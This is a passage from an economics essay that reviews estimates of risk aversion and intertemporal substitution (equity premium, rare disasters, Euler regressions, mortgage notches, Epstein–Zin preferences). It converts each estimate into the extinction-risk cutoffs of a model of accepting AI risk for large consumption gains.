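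The covariance formula assumes that investors worry only about ordinary ups and downs like those of the past century. In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that they also fear a collapse. In his example, a 1-in-100 yearly chance that consumption falls by 25% accounts for the premium if γ is 10. Mehra and Prescott objected that US data showed no such fall. They also argued that the safe rate should have dropped when disaster seemed more likely, for instance before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but had not.

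Barro answered the first objection with data from other countries. In a sample of 35 countries, he counted 60 occasions in the twentieth century when output per person fell by at least 15%, which implies a 1.7% chance per country per year. Most came with the two world wars and the Great Depression. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%.

Disasters have a large effect on the premium because marginal utility rises so steeply as consumption falls. Barro and Jin (2009), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, give the amount that they add:

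p × E{b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]}

p is the yearly probability of a disaster, and b is the fraction of both consumption and stock value that it destroys. The square bracket is how much more an extra dollar is worth in the disaster than in a normal year. If γ is 4 and p is 1%, a disaster that halves consumption makes a dollar 16 times as valuable and adds 7.5 percentage points to the premium, while one that destroys a quarter of consumption adds only about half a point.

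In Barro's main calculation, which also allows for governments partly defaulting on their debt during disasters, γ = 4 gives a premium of 3.6%. Allowing for corporate borrowing, which concentrates the risk on shareholders, raises the premium to 5.4%. Including disasters lowers the safe rate from 12.7% to 3.5%. At γ = 3, the premium is only 2.4% and the safe rate is 6.1%. Matching a premium of 7% requires γ = 4.3.

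Barro's γ is much closer to what people's other choices suggest, but it depends on the disasters he assumes. It would be 3.3 if every disaster halved output and 10 if every disaster cut output by a quarter.

Barro and Jin fitted a curve to the sizes of 99 falls in consumption of 10% or more, which let them include disasters worse than any on record. They got a γ of about 3, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 4. A simpler curve that fits the largest disasters less well gave about 4. The interval covers uncertainty about how common huge disasters are, but its calculation assumes that fear of disasters explains the whole premium. In their formula, the premium becomes infinite if γ is too high given the thickness of the tail of disaster sizes, so the estimate depends heavily on events that nobody has observed. In the published version, Barro and Jin (2011) write that good estimates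 of relative risk aversion "do not exist".

Ghosh and Julliard (2012), in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, conclude that rare events probably can't explain it. They estimated γ by a method that allows disasters to be more likely than their frequency in the data suggests. Their estimate was still very high, both in US data going back to 1890 and in eight other rich countries. Disasters of the sizes on record could explain the premium only if one struck every 6 to 10 years, compared with every 59 years in Barro's calculation. Ghosh and Julliard also simulated histories in which disasters were as likely as the explanation requires. A premium as puzzling as the real one seldom appeared, because most countries' records would then have included the disasters.

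Much of the disagreement is about how quickly disasters unfold. Barro's model treats a fall that took four or five years as instantaneous, which makes it far more frightening to an investor. He tested whether this mattered by lengthening the model's periods to between three and five years and measuring each fall against normal growth. The premium at γ = 4 hardly changed, but the whole loss still occurred within one period.

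The predicted premium also depends on how much consumption recovers after a disaster. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Emi Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa, uses data from 24 countries to estimate a model in which disasters unfold over several years. About half of the lost consumption later came back. Disaster risk still produced a sizable premium, but it was substantially smaller than in the simpler models, so matching the data would require a higher γ than Barro's.

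### Habits

Habit models keep ordinary risks and change the utility function. People get utility from the amount by which their consumption exceeds what they are used to, x, so u depends on c − x. If someone is used to 80% of what they now consume, a 2% fall in consumption wipes out 10% of the part that counts. Their aversion to small gambles is

γ/(1 − x/c)

which is five times the underlying γ. Habits also help with the safe rate, because people so exposed to small losses want to hold more safe assets.

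Habit models still require strong aversion to risk. If fitting the premium takes a figure of 48, a habit equal to 80% of consumption lowers the underlying γ to about 10, and lowering it to 2 would take a habit of about 96%. For this reason, Mehra and Prescott conclude that habits have done better at explaining the safe rate than the premium. The simplest versions also wrongly predict that the safe rate swings widely over time. A 1999 model by John Campbell and John Cochrane avoids that problem and fits both returns by assuming that risk aversion rises sharply when a recession becomes likely. Mehra and Prescott consider it an open question whether real investors' risk aversion changes that much.

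For the extinction models, the difference between underlying γ and aversion to small gambles matters more than whether habits solve the puzzle. Suppose someone has an underlying γ of 2 and a habit equal to 80% of their consumption, which raises their aversion to small gambles to 10. If consumption grows tenfold and the habit stays fixed, that aversion falls to about 2.2. If the habit grows with consumption, the comparison between a rich future and a poor one still follows the underlying γ of 2. A researcher who used 10 in a model of 50-fold gains would be using a number that applies only to small, sudden changes.

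### Who owns stocks, and what else they risk

The covariance formula uses average consumption, but many households own no stocks. If stockholders' consumption moves with the market three times as strongly as average consumption does, the γ that fits the premium is a third as high. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) reports that studies of stockholders alone tend to find much lower risk aversion.

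One reason people stay out of the stock market is that they cannot borrow. In a model by George Constantinides, John Donaldson and Mehra, young workers would like to buy stocks with borrowed money, since most of their future income is wages and stocks would spread their risk. Lenders will not accept future wages as collateral, so middle-aged people own the stocks. They demand a high return because their retirement depends on how the market does. When the model lets the young borrow, the equity premium shrinks, but the safe rate rises and the risk-free rate puzzle reappears.

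Average consumption also understates the risk to individual households. In a recession, most people keep their jobs and average consumption dips slightly, but a few people lose a large part of their income and cannot insure against it. Stocks do badly at the same time, so they are a poor investment for anyone worried about being laid off. The income losses have to be lasting to matter much, because households can cover temporary ones with savings.

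Alon Brav, Constantinides and Christopher Geczy tested the idea in 2002 with data on the consumption of individual US households. According to Mehra and Prescott's review, a γ between 2 and 4 was consistent with the equity premium when they used the household data, but no value of γ was consistent with it when they used average consumption.

### What the premium measures

Each of these repairs adds something that makes stocks less attractive to own, so a smaller γ is enough to explain the premium. Taken at face value as estimates of η, the results would imply very different tolerance for AI risk. The last column below shows what each value implies in Jones's model of a permanent choice, in which AI either kills everyone or brings infinite consumption. The premium being explained differs slightly across studies, from about 5% to 7%.

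| Risk that explains the premium | γ | Risk cutoff if η = γ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fluctuations, rich countries since 1954 | 175 | 0.0005% |
| Ordinary fluctuations, United States 1889–1978 | 48 | 0.007% |
| Disasters that each destroy a quarter of output | 10 | 0.2% |
| Disasters as recorded in the twentieth century | 4.3 | 1.1% |
| Disasters, including some worse than any on record | about 3 | 2.6% |
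| Lasting income losses that households cannot insure | 2 to 4 | 7.1% to 1.3% |

Part of the premium may not be compensation for risk. Prescott and Ellen McGrattan attribute much of the high return on US stocks between 1960 and 2000 to changes in taxes and regulation. The tax rate on corporate payouts to shareholders fell from 43% to 17%, and pension funds and retirement accounts, which had held almost no stocks in 1962, came to own about half of them. These changes raised stock prices more than investors had expected. Treasury bills may pay little because they are as convenient as cash. Mehra (2007) reviews two decades of research in *The Equity Premium Puzzle* and concludes that the premium is not a reward for bearing risk that investors cannot diversify away.

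If that is right, stock returns are compatible with a γ of 1. Mehra and Prescott think log utility fits the evidence from business cycles best. They compare estimating γ from stock returns to measuring gravity by dropping a feather from the Leaning Tower of Pisa and assuming no air resistance. Barro gets a γ of about 4 from much the same returns. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, an η of 4 allows an extinction risk of 1.3%, while log utility allows any risk short of certain extinction.

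The equity premium gives some support to an elasticity above 1, since versions of the method that account for real disasters or household losses mostly give estimates between 2 and 4. But that support depends on the premium being compensation for those risks.

Even then, the estimates come almost entirely from losses. Barro notes that adding booms as large and as likely as the disasters would barely change his results, because an extra dollar is worth so little to people who have just become much richer. Stock prices can therefore show how much investors fear losing half of what they have, but they contain very little information about the value of a 50-fold gain, which Jones's cutoffs depend on.

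## How saving responds to interest rates

Economists can also estimate η from how people spread their spending over time. The higher η is, the less people postpone spending when the interest rate rises. Most careful studies find that people postpone only a little spending, which in the standard model implies an η of about 3 or more.

### From the Euler equation to a regression

Without risk, the Euler equation used for stock returns reduces to the Ramsey rule:

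r = ρ + η × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is the household's impatience and g is the growth rate of its consumption. Solving for growth gives

g = ψ × (r − ρ), where ψ = 1/η

Economists estimate the second equation by regressing consumption growth on the interest rate:

consumption growth = constant + ψ × expected real interest rate + surprise

Nobody has to know how impatient people are, because impatience only affects the constant. The reciprocal of the slope is the estimate of η.

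A household takes the interest rate r as given and chooses its consumption growth g, while a government forecasts g and uses the Ramsey rule to find its discount rate. If growth is 2% and impatience is 0.5%, the discount rate at η = 1 is 2.5%, and $1,000 of benefits in 50 years is worth about $290 today. At η = 3 the rate is 6.5% and the benefits are worth $43, and at η = 10 the rate is 20.5% and they are worth 9 cents.

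Researchers usually measure consumption as spending per person on goods that people use up quickly, since a car bought this year is still useful years later. They measure the interest rate as the return on Treasury bills, savings accounts or stocks. Households plan around the return they expect, but the data show the return they actually got. Good economic news can raise both stock prices and spending in the same year, and researchers using a simple regression would then wrongly attribute the rise in spending to the interest rate.

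Researchers usually address this problem with instruments, in this case facts that households already knew when they made their plans, such as past inflation and interest rates. They then use only the part of the return that these facts predict. Old information should be unrelated to later surprises, so this isolates the response to the expected return.

### Hall's near-zero estimate

Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, applied this method to US data from the 1920s to 1983. Even simple five-year averages show the main pattern. Apart from three of the periods, consumption grew at a little under 3% a year while the real interest rate ranged from −5% to +5%. If ψ were 1, consumption growth should also have varied by about ten percentage points.

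Some earlier studies had put ψ near 1. Hall attributed their results largely to the timing of the instruments. Consumption data are averages over a month, a quarter or a year, so news that arrives halfway through one year affects that year's average and, more fully, the next year's. Last year's consumption growth therefore contains some of the same surprises as this year's and is not a valid instrument. When Hall used such instruments on monthly data for 1959–1978, he got a ψ of 0.98. Adding five more years of data halved the estimate to 0.48, and when he used older instruments and matched the dates better, it fell to −0.03.

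That last figure has a standard error of 0.38, so it hardly rules out a ψ of 0.5. Hall's more precise evidence comes from a survey of economists' stock price forecasts, which measures expected returns directly and needs no instruments. It gives a ψ of 0.07 with a standard error of 0.05. Annual data on Treasury bills going back to 1924 give −0.40, with a standard error of 0.20. A negative ψ makes no economic sense, and Hall took the result only as a lack of evidence that ψ is positive. He concluded that ψ is "unlikely to be much above 0.1", which implies an η of at least about 10.

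An η of 10 also implies interest rates far above the actual ones, a problem known as the risk-free rate puzzle. Dividing the average return on safe US debt by average consumption growth gives an η of only about 0.4, even if people have no impatience. The level of interest rates therefore implies a very low η, while how saving responds to changes in them implies a very high one. This is a reason to doubt that either estimate measures only the curvature of utility.

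### The missing negative estimates

Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of ψ from 169 published studies and found strong publication bias, meaning that researchers report significant or expected results more often than others. Theory rules out a negative ψ, so a researcher who gets one may try another specification. But if the true value is close to zero, imprecise studies should produce negative estimates almost half the time, and leaving those out biases the average upward. For example, if the true value were zero and the standard error 0.3, the positive estimates alone would average 0.24.

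Havranek calculates that this selection has raised the average by about 0.5. After he corrects for it, estimates from economy-wide data average zero, while studies of individual households that own assets still give 0.3 to 0.4. His best guess for ψ is about 1/3, which corresponds to an η of 3.

Correcting for publication bias matters for models of AI. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, sets η at about 1.5, based on an uncorrected average US estimate of ψ of 0.594. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, raising η from 1.5 to 3 lowers the risk cutoff from 17% to 2.6%.

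### Mortgage borrowers

Instruments do not fully solve the problem that interest rates can change for reasons that also affect spending. A central bank may cut rates because it expects a recession, while households cut their spending because they expect one too. Gruber (2013), in *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, avoided this problem by comparing people who pay different tax rates on income from savings. He estimated ψ at about 2, one of the highest estimates in the literature, which implies an η of 0.5.

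*Estimating the elasticity of intertemporal substitution using mortgage notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2020) uses a different source of variation, from the UK mortgage market. British banks charge a higher rate on the whole loan once it passes 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% or 85% of the home's value. At the 80% threshold, the rate jumps by almost half a percentage point. On a £200,000 home, someone who borrows £162,000 instead of £160,000 pays up to £800 more interest a year, on top of the interest on the extra £2,000. To avoid this, the borrower has to spend less now to have more later, which is the choice that ψ describes.

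The data cover more than 550,000 loans that homeowners refinanced between 2008 and 2014. These homeowners were deciding how much to borrow without also deciding which home to buy. Many of them borrowed just under a threshold above which the interest rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point. On average, they cut their borrowing by almost 2% of the home's value to avoid the higher rate.

That response was small given the incentive, which was very strong because the higher rate applied to the entire loan. Best and colleagues simulated borrowers with a ψ of 1 and found that many would cut their loans past several thresholds at once, and that almost all loans above 70% would be right at the thresholds. Real borrowers behaved very differently. The estimates of ψ range from 0.03 to 0.18 across the five thresholds and average about 0.1.

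The estimate of 0.1 already corrects for borrowers who did not notice the thresholds. Best and colleagues measured this inattention using loans barely above a threshold, which no attentive borrower should choose, however little they want to shift their spending. About 30% of the borrowers who would normally have such loans still had them. Even if every borrower in the range above a threshold where loans are unusually scarce was inattentive, ψ would rise only to about 0.3. This is the most convincing evidence for a low ψ, although it comes only from people with mortgages in one country in the years after a financial crisis.

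*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (Cai 2025) returns to economy-wide data but uses professional forecasts to measure what people expect. Cai studies how Americans responded to news about oil supply between 1985 and 2017. When such news raised oil prices, incomes, real interest rates and consumption all fell for a long time. If ψ were high, the lower rates should have encouraged people to spend. Cai estimates ψ at 0.00 in a model with one typical household, and at 0.08 or 0.09 in two models in which households differ.

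These low estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. Microeconomic studies find that people spend roughly 20% of a windfall within three months, far more than in Cai's main estimates. When he makes both models match that figure, ψ is 0.05 in the model with precautionary saving and 0.80 in the one without. The same data therefore imply an η of either 20 or 1.25, depending on the model.

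| Evidence | ψ | η = 1/ψ | Risk cutoff with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber, taxes on savings | 2 | 0.5 | any risk short of certainty |
| Cai, 20% of windfalls spent, no precautionary saving | 0.80 | 1.25 | 32% |
| Havranek, best guess | 1/3 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Best and colleagues, maximum inattention | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.0% |
| Best and colleagues, main estimate | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Cai, 20% of windfalls spent, with precautionary saving | 0.05 | 20 | 0.04% |

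### Weak instruments

Researchers can regress consumption growth on the interest rate to estimate ψ, or regress the interest rate on consumption growth to estimate η directly. In both cases, an instrument is useful only if it predicts the explanatory variable. With good instruments and plenty of data, the two estimates should be close to reciprocals of each other.

*Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (Lane and Windmeijer, 2025) runs the regression both ways for eleven countries. For the United States, the most common method gives a ψ of 0.06, which implies an η of about 17, but the reversed regression gives an η of 0.68. A second method, whose two estimates are always exact reciprocals, gives a ψ of 0.03 and an η of 34. The common method goes wrong in the reversed regression because past economic data predict interest rates moderately well but barely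 predict consumption growth. An η near 1 from a reversed regression therefore deserves little weight.

*Risk aversion vs. intertemporal substitution*, by Neely, Roy and Whiteman, traces the disagreement between Hall and earlier economists to the same weakness. Other economists have suspected that the instruments are invalid, because standard tests often reject them. Lane and Windmeijer show that a common version of these tests rejects valid but weak instruments too often, and conclude that invalid instruments probably do not explain why estimates of ψ vary so much.

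### Households that cannot borrow

The Euler equation applies only to people who can both save and borrow. Someone who wants to borrow but can't will spend all their income, whatever the interest rate. If such households account for half of all consumption and the others have a ψ of 0.5, national consumption will respond as if ψ were about 0.25. A researcher using national data would then report an η of about 4, even though the households that can borrow have an η of 2.

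ψ is also easy to confuse with the effect of interest rates on how much people spend today. Higher rates encourage people to postpone spending, but they also make savers richer. *The Response of Consumption to Interest Rates with Borrowing Constraints* (Roulleau-Pasdeloup, 2026) shows that above a certain level of wealth, a permanent rise in the interest rate can increase consumption today. With isoelastic utility, this can happen whenever ψ is below 1. A rise in spending after a rate increase is therefore not evidence that people are unwilling to shift consumption over time.

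### Different people, different elasticities

Even households that can borrow freely may differ in how willing they are to postpone consumption. Guvenen's *Reconciling Conflicting Evidence on the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* uses differences between stockholders and everyone else to explain why consumption data suggest a ψ near zero while models of growth and business cycles need one near 1. Most consumption is by people who own few or no stocks, so consumption data mainly reflect their low ψ. Investment and growth depend mostly on the higher ψ of stockholders, who own most of the capital.

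Havránek, Horváth and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, also find larger values of ψ in rich countries, in countries where more people own stocks, and among rich households. If this reflects preferences, η falls as people get richer, and a constant η fitted to today's incomes would undervalue very large gains. But rich people also run into borrowing limits less often, which would produce the same pattern with no change in η. The British mortgage data show little sign of this pattern. Estimates of ψ were slightly higher among borrowers with lower incomes and stayed between 0.02 and 0.15 in every group.

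Differences between people also complicate converting ψ into η. Suppose half the population has a ψ of 0.25 and the other half a ψ of 1. The average ψ is 0.625, and its reciprocal is 1.6. But the two groups have η values of 4 and 1, which average 2.5. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, an η of 1.6 gives a risk cutoff of 14%, while 2.5 gives 4%.

The figure of 1.6 correctly predicts how total consumption responds to interest rates if the two groups consume equal amounts, but it is not the η of a typical person. A planner who adds up everyone's utility should not use 2.5 either, because utility has no upper limit for the group with an η of 1. The planner would therefore accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. For very large gains, the people with the lowest η can determine how much risk the planner accepts, even if they are a small minority.

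Averaging the reciprocals of published estimates doesn't solve the problem either, because estimates of ψ close to zero produce extreme values of η. In Lane and Windmeijer's data, Sweden's ψ rounds to zero and the corresponding η is −400. Havranek avoids such results by averaging ψ before taking the reciprocal, but if people really differ in ψ, the resulting η of 3 is lower than the average η across people.

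### Time or risk?

Hall did not think that his estimates measured risk aversion. In the standard model, a ψ near zero would mean that people are almost infinitely averse to risk, yet people take risks all the time. He pointed to newer models with separate parameters for risk and time, in which ψ alone determines how consumption growth responds to the expected interest rate. He argued that measuring risk aversion requires comparing the returns on different assets, as studies of the equity premium do.

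Kocherlakota (1990), in *Disentangling the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion from the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, came to a different view of the standard model. Like Weil, he considered the case in which past growth does not help to predict future growth. In that case, separating γ from ψ does not help to explain asset prices, because a change in ψ cannot be distinguished from a change in impatience. The curvature economists estimate with the standard model is therefore risk aversion, not the reciprocal of ψ. Kocherlakota found that this case describes annual US data fairly well. As Elminejad and colleagues point out, Havranek's ψ of 1/3 translates into a risk aversion of 3 only if Kocherlakota's argument applies.

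The two positions can be reconciled. If growth were completely unpredictable, the expected interest rate in Kocherlakota's economy would never change, and there would be no variation for Hall's regression to use. Real consumption growth is close to unpredictable, which is also why the instruments are weak. Hall's interpretation is more convincing where people clearly face different interest rates. A British mortgage borrower, for example, knows the rates on both sides of a threshold and chooses between spending now and later. In their fuller model, Best and colleagues let risk aversion vary separately from ψ, and ψ stayed near 0.1. The mortgage evidence therefore shows that people strongly prefer smooth consumption over time, but it gives little indication of how they would feel about a gamble.

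## Epstein–Zin preferences and the separate estimates of risk and time attitudes

Under the standard model, the British mortgage borrowers' ψ of 0.1 implies a γ of 10. But a person can dislike gambling much more than an uneven income, or the reverse. Someone who gambles lives through only one of the possible outcomes, while someone with an uneven income lives through both the good years and the bad ones.

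### The formula

The preferences that Epstein and Zin proposed in 1989 use both parameters:

U_t = [(1−β)c_t^(1−1/ψ) + β(E[U_{t+1}^(1−γ)])^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ))]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

Here c_t is consumption this year, U_{t+1} is utility from next year onward, and β is the weight on the future. The formula is recursive, so this year's utility depends on next year's, which depends on the following year's, and so on. U_t is measured in units of consumption. It is the constant yearly consumption that a person would find as good as the uncertain future they face.

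The calculation starts with the risk. Next year's utility is uncertain, so the formula replaces it with a certainty equivalent, m, the sure amount that the person would accept in its place:

m = (E[U_{t+1}^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

Only γ matters here. If next year's utility is equally likely to be 30 or 70, m is 42 at γ = 2 and 32.4 at γ = 10. The formula then averages m with this year's consumption:

U_t = [(1−β)c_t^(1−1/ψ) + βm^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

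This step uses ψ and not γ. A low ψ pulls the average toward the worse year. With equal weights, the average of 30 and 58 is 41.7 at ψ = 1, 39.5 at ψ = 1/2 and 32.4 at ψ = 0.1. (When either parameter equals 1, logarithms replace the powers.)

If γ = 1/ψ, the exponent (1−1/ψ)/(1−γ) equals 1. Raising both sides of the formula to the power 1−γ then gives

U_t^(1−γ) = (1−β)c_t^(1−γ) + βE[U_{t+1}^(1−γ)]

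If we substitute the same equation for next year's utility, and then for each later year's, we get a discounted sum of expected c^(1−γ), which is the standard model with η = γ.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Suppose someone can consume $40,000 this year and $40,000 next year, and gives the two years equal weight. If they save instead, they consume $30,000 this year and a certain $58,000 next year. If they gamble, they still consume $40,000 this year, but are equally likely to consume $30,000 or $70,000 next year. The table gives the value of each plan as a steady yearly amount of consumption.

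| γ | ψ | No change | Save | Gamble | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | $40,000 | $39,500 | $41,000 | gamble |
| 10 | 1/2 | $40,000 | $39,500 | $35,800 | no change |
| 2 | 1 | $40,000 | $41,700 | $41,000 | save |

Raising γ from 2 to 10 makes the gamble unattractive but doesn't affect saving, which involves no risk. Raising ψ from 1/2 to 1 makes saving the best plan and barely affects the gamble. The standard model allows only the combination in the first row, because it requires ψ = 1/γ. In that model, raising γ to 10 would force ψ down to 0.1 and lower the value of riskless saving to $32,400.

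### Preferring to know early

Separating the parameters has the side effect that a person can value learning an outcome early even when they cannot act on it. Suppose the coin in the gamble could be tossed today instead of next year. This year's consumption is $40,000 either way, so the person cannot use the news. In the standard model, they would not care when the coin was tossed. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1/2, however, the gamble is worth $35,800 if the toss is next year and $36,900 if it is today. The person would give up 3% of their consumption in both years to know the result sooner.

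An early toss replaces uncertainty with unevenness that the person knows about in advance, so someone who dislikes uncertainty more than unevenness is better off with it. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, people prefer early news if γ is greater than 1/ψ and late news if γ is less than 1/ψ, and they are indifferent if the two are equal.

### Long-run risk

One of the best-known explanations of the equity premium puzzle relies heavily on this preference. In *Risks for the Long Run*, Bansal and Yaron (2004) assume that the economy's expected growth rate drifts slowly. In their main example, a typical month's news changes expected monthly growth by only about 0.03 percentage points. But the change takes almost three years to fade by half, so it eventually moves the level of consumption by about 1.6%. That is twice the effect of a typical ordinary shock, which moves consumption by 0.8% at once.

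Investors in the model fear bad news about long-run growth, and stocks fall when it arrives. Bansal (2007), in *Long-Run Risks and Financial Markets*, shows how much extra return they demand for each kind of risk. For ordinary shocks, the price of risk is γ. For news about long-run growth, it is

(γ − 1/ψ) × a factor that rises with the persistence of growth

With Bansal and Yaron's γ of 10 and ψ of 1.5, the price of short-run consumption risk is 10 and the price of long-run risk is about 17. In the standard model, γ − 1/ψ is zero, so long-run risk carries no separate premium, however persistent it is.

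The model also requires ψ above 1. When people learn that the economy will grow faster, they want to invest more because returns will be higher, but they also want to spend more now because they will be richer. If ψ is below 1, the second effect is stronger, and good news about growth lowers the value of a claim on all future consumption. A rise in economic uncertainty would then raise that value, whereas in the data stock prices fall relative to dividends when uncertainty rises. A high ψ also avoids the risk-free rate puzzle, since average growth of 1.8% a year adds only 1.2 percentage points to the risk-free rate at ψ = 1.5.

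A ψ of 1.5 conflicts with Hall's estimates, which were close to zero. Bansal and Yaron reply that Hall's regression is biased when uncertainty changes over time. In their model, greater uncertainty lowers the interest rate without changing expected consumption growth, so a regression would find that growth hardly responds to interest rates even if ψ were above 1. That is a reasonable objection to estimates from national data, but it doesn't explain the British mortgage estimate of 0.1, which comes from borrowers who faced different rates at the same time.

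There is also little direct evidence of the slow drift in growth. Bansal and Yaron acknowledge that it is very hard to distinguish from unpredictable growth in samples of realistic length. Statistical studies that Bansal cites do find a long-run component, but a γ of 10 in this model, like a γ of 4 in rare-disaster models, depends on a risk for which there is only weak historical evidence.

### What early news would be worth

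Larry Epstein, who helped invent these preferences, criticizes how economists use them. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) calculate the timing premium for people with the assumed parameters. This is the largest share of consumption, now and in every later year, that a person would give up to learn next month what all their future consumption will be, if they could not use the information to change it.

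| Model | γ | ψ | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable growth | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Long-run risk, Bansal and Yaron | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability (Barro) | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, changing probability (Jessica Wachter) | 3 | 1 | 42% |

Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would therefore give up $12,400 of it every year for information with no practical use, which Epstein and colleagues find implausible. The same person would give up 57% of their consumption to remove the risk altogether, so getting the information early would be worth more than half as much to them as removing the risk.

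The first two rows have the same γ and ψ, so the difference between them comes from how persistent growth is. When ψ is 1, this can be seen in a formula. If growth is unpredictable and σ is its standard deviation, the timing premium is

1 − exp[−½(γ − 1) × β²σ²/(1 − β²)]

The premium is zero at γ = 1, where γ equals 1/ψ. The persistence that Bansal and Yaron assume makes the bracketed expression about 4.7 times as large.

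Epstein and colleagues argue that people's willingness to pay to avoid years of worry cannot justify the premium within this model. People who disliked waiting would be more willing to take a gamble when its outcome was due soon than when it was years away, and the recursive formula rules out that change in preference. The question is also about consumption that the person cannot change, so early news doesn't help with planning as news about income would. There is also some evidence of the opposite preference, since many people at risk of a disease choose not to learn their test results, even though knowing would help them.

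Epstein and colleagues concede that their judgment rests on introspection and that others may disagree. They know of no market data or experiments that measure how much people would pay for early news. But the problem they identify comes from the formula itself, which uses only two parameters, γ and ψ, to represent attitudes to risk, to uneven consumption and to the timing of news. An economist who sets γ and ψ to match the first two attitudes has no control over the third. A small timing premium requires ψ to be close to 1/γ, or about 0.1 when γ = 10, and the asset-pricing models then no longer fit the data.

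### A thousand estimates of risk aversion

Bansal and Yaron chose their γ rather than estimating it, but many other studies have estimated γ separately from ψ. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collect 1,021 estimates from 92 of these studies in *Relative Risk Aversion*, the published version of their 2022 working paper. All 92 use the consumption Euler equation, and 90% of the estimates come from models with Epstein–Zin preferences.

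The average estimate of γ is 7.5 in economics journals and 45 in finance journals, but Elminejad and colleagues find that publication bias exaggerates both about sevenfold, far more than the twofold exaggeration typical in economics. As with ψ, researchers distrust negative estimates, but theory sets no upper limit that would make them equally suspicious of a γ of 60. Estimates with larger standard errors tend to be higher, and extrapolating to a standard error of zero gives an average of about 1 in economics and 1 to 3 in finance. After several other corrections, Elminejad and colleagues settle on a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

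The finance range is the less certain of the two. Five more flexible corrections give estimates from 0.6 to 11.2. Elminejad and colleagues have good reason to distrust the highest figure, because the method behind it fails a test of its own assumptions. But the method that gives 0.6 for finance and 0.4 for economics is more credible than the rest. The others assume that without publication bias, precise and imprecise studies would find the same γ on average, which need not be true when the studies' methods differ. Elminejad and colleagues also predict that a study with their preferred design would find a γ of 1.2 in economics and 7.2 in finance, with 95% intervals of roughly −10 to 13 and −4 to 18.

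A household's γ doesn't depend on which field studies it, so the gap between finance and economics estimates must come from how researchers measure γ. Finance studies rely almost entirely on asset prices, while economics studies more often use data on the whole economy. The finance estimate would therefore be more distorted if stocks earn their premium for reasons other than risk. Estimates of γ for stockholders are about 6 lower than those for mixed samples, after accounting for other differences between the studies.

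The values economists assume in their models bear little relation to these estimates. Elminejad and colleagues gathered 446 assumed values from 200 studies, again only from models that separate γ from ψ. The most common assumed value is 10, while the most common estimate is 1. Many of these studies simply cite Mehra and Prescott's upper limit of 10. Such choices also affect public policy. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, use Epstein–Zin preferences to estimate the damage from an extra ton of carbon emitted in 2005. When they vary γ, ψ and other key inputs over plausible ranges, the estimate runs from $35 to $115.

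Elminejad and colleagues say that a γ of 1 does not support log utility, because log utility also requires a ψ of 1, and Havranek's best guess for ψ is 1/3. A person with a γ of 1 and a ψ of 1/3 is fairly relaxed about gambles but wants smooth consumption over time, and no single value of η describes both attitudes. Such a person would also prefer to get news late rather than early, the opposite of what long-run risk models assume. In finance, though, a γ of 3 is within the corrected range and equals 1/ψ, so Elminejad and colleagues consider the standard model with an η of 3 roughly consistent with the finance evidence.

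### Swedish households

Pairing a γ from one set of studies with a ψ from another assumes that both describe the same people. Calvet, Campbell and colleagues (2021) avoid this assumption in *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* by estimating both for the same households. They use Swedish tax records for 1999–2007, which show what each household earned, owned and owed. In a 2025 revision, they use data on 298,646 households that held some risky investments outside their pensions, and sort them into 4,264 groups whose members have similar education, jobs, ages, wealth and portfolios.

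For each group, they simulate households aged 40 to 60 saving for retirement under 2,760 combinations of γ, ψ and impatience. They then choose the combination that best matches the group's actual wealth and the share of it held in risky assets. They infer γ mostly from the risky share, and ψ from how fast households build up their savings when they have less wealth than they need. The higher a household's ψ, the more sharply it cuts its spending to catch up.

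The median γ is 7.5, and most groups are close to it. The median ψ is 0.7, but a tenth of households are at 0.02 or below and another tenth are at 5 or above. The standard model ties a high γ to a low ψ, but in the Swedish data the correlation between the two is only −0.09.

The estimates of γ are statistically precise, but they depend on what households expect to earn from risky assets. In the simplest portfolio model, which has no wages, γ equals the risky asset's expected premium divided by the product of its variance and the share of wealth invested in it. Calvet and colleagues assume a premium of 3.5% and a standard deviation of 13.3%, and the average household has 65% of its wealth in risky assets, so this model would give a γ of about 3. The full model gives a higher figure largely because it counts future wages as wealth. Those wages are safer than stocks, so the same portfolio looks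 much more cautious. When Calvet and colleagues let groups have different expectations about returns, the median γ stays at 7.5, but the standard deviation of γ more than doubles.

The evidence on ψ is weaker. In simulated data, the wealth and portfolio figures explain 91% of the variation in γ but only 2% of the variation in ψ. Comparing households with similar starting wealth raises the share for ψ to between 17% and 64%. For some groups the data are still so uninformative that Calvet and colleagues add a small penalty to keep ψ near 1. Even so, ψ is significantly below 1 for 37% of households and significantly above 1 for only 5%. Richer households tend to have higher values, and weighting by wealth raises the median to 1.2. The weighted median is closer to the 1.5 that Bansal and Yaron need, and it may be better for explaining asset prices, since wealthy people own most of the assets.

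Calvet and colleagues can reject the standard model's restriction, γ = 1/ψ, for only 24% of these households, partly because ψ is hard to measure. Imposing the restriction raises the typical error in fitting their wealth and portfolios only from 7.5% to 8.1%, while giving every household the same preferences raises it to 22%.

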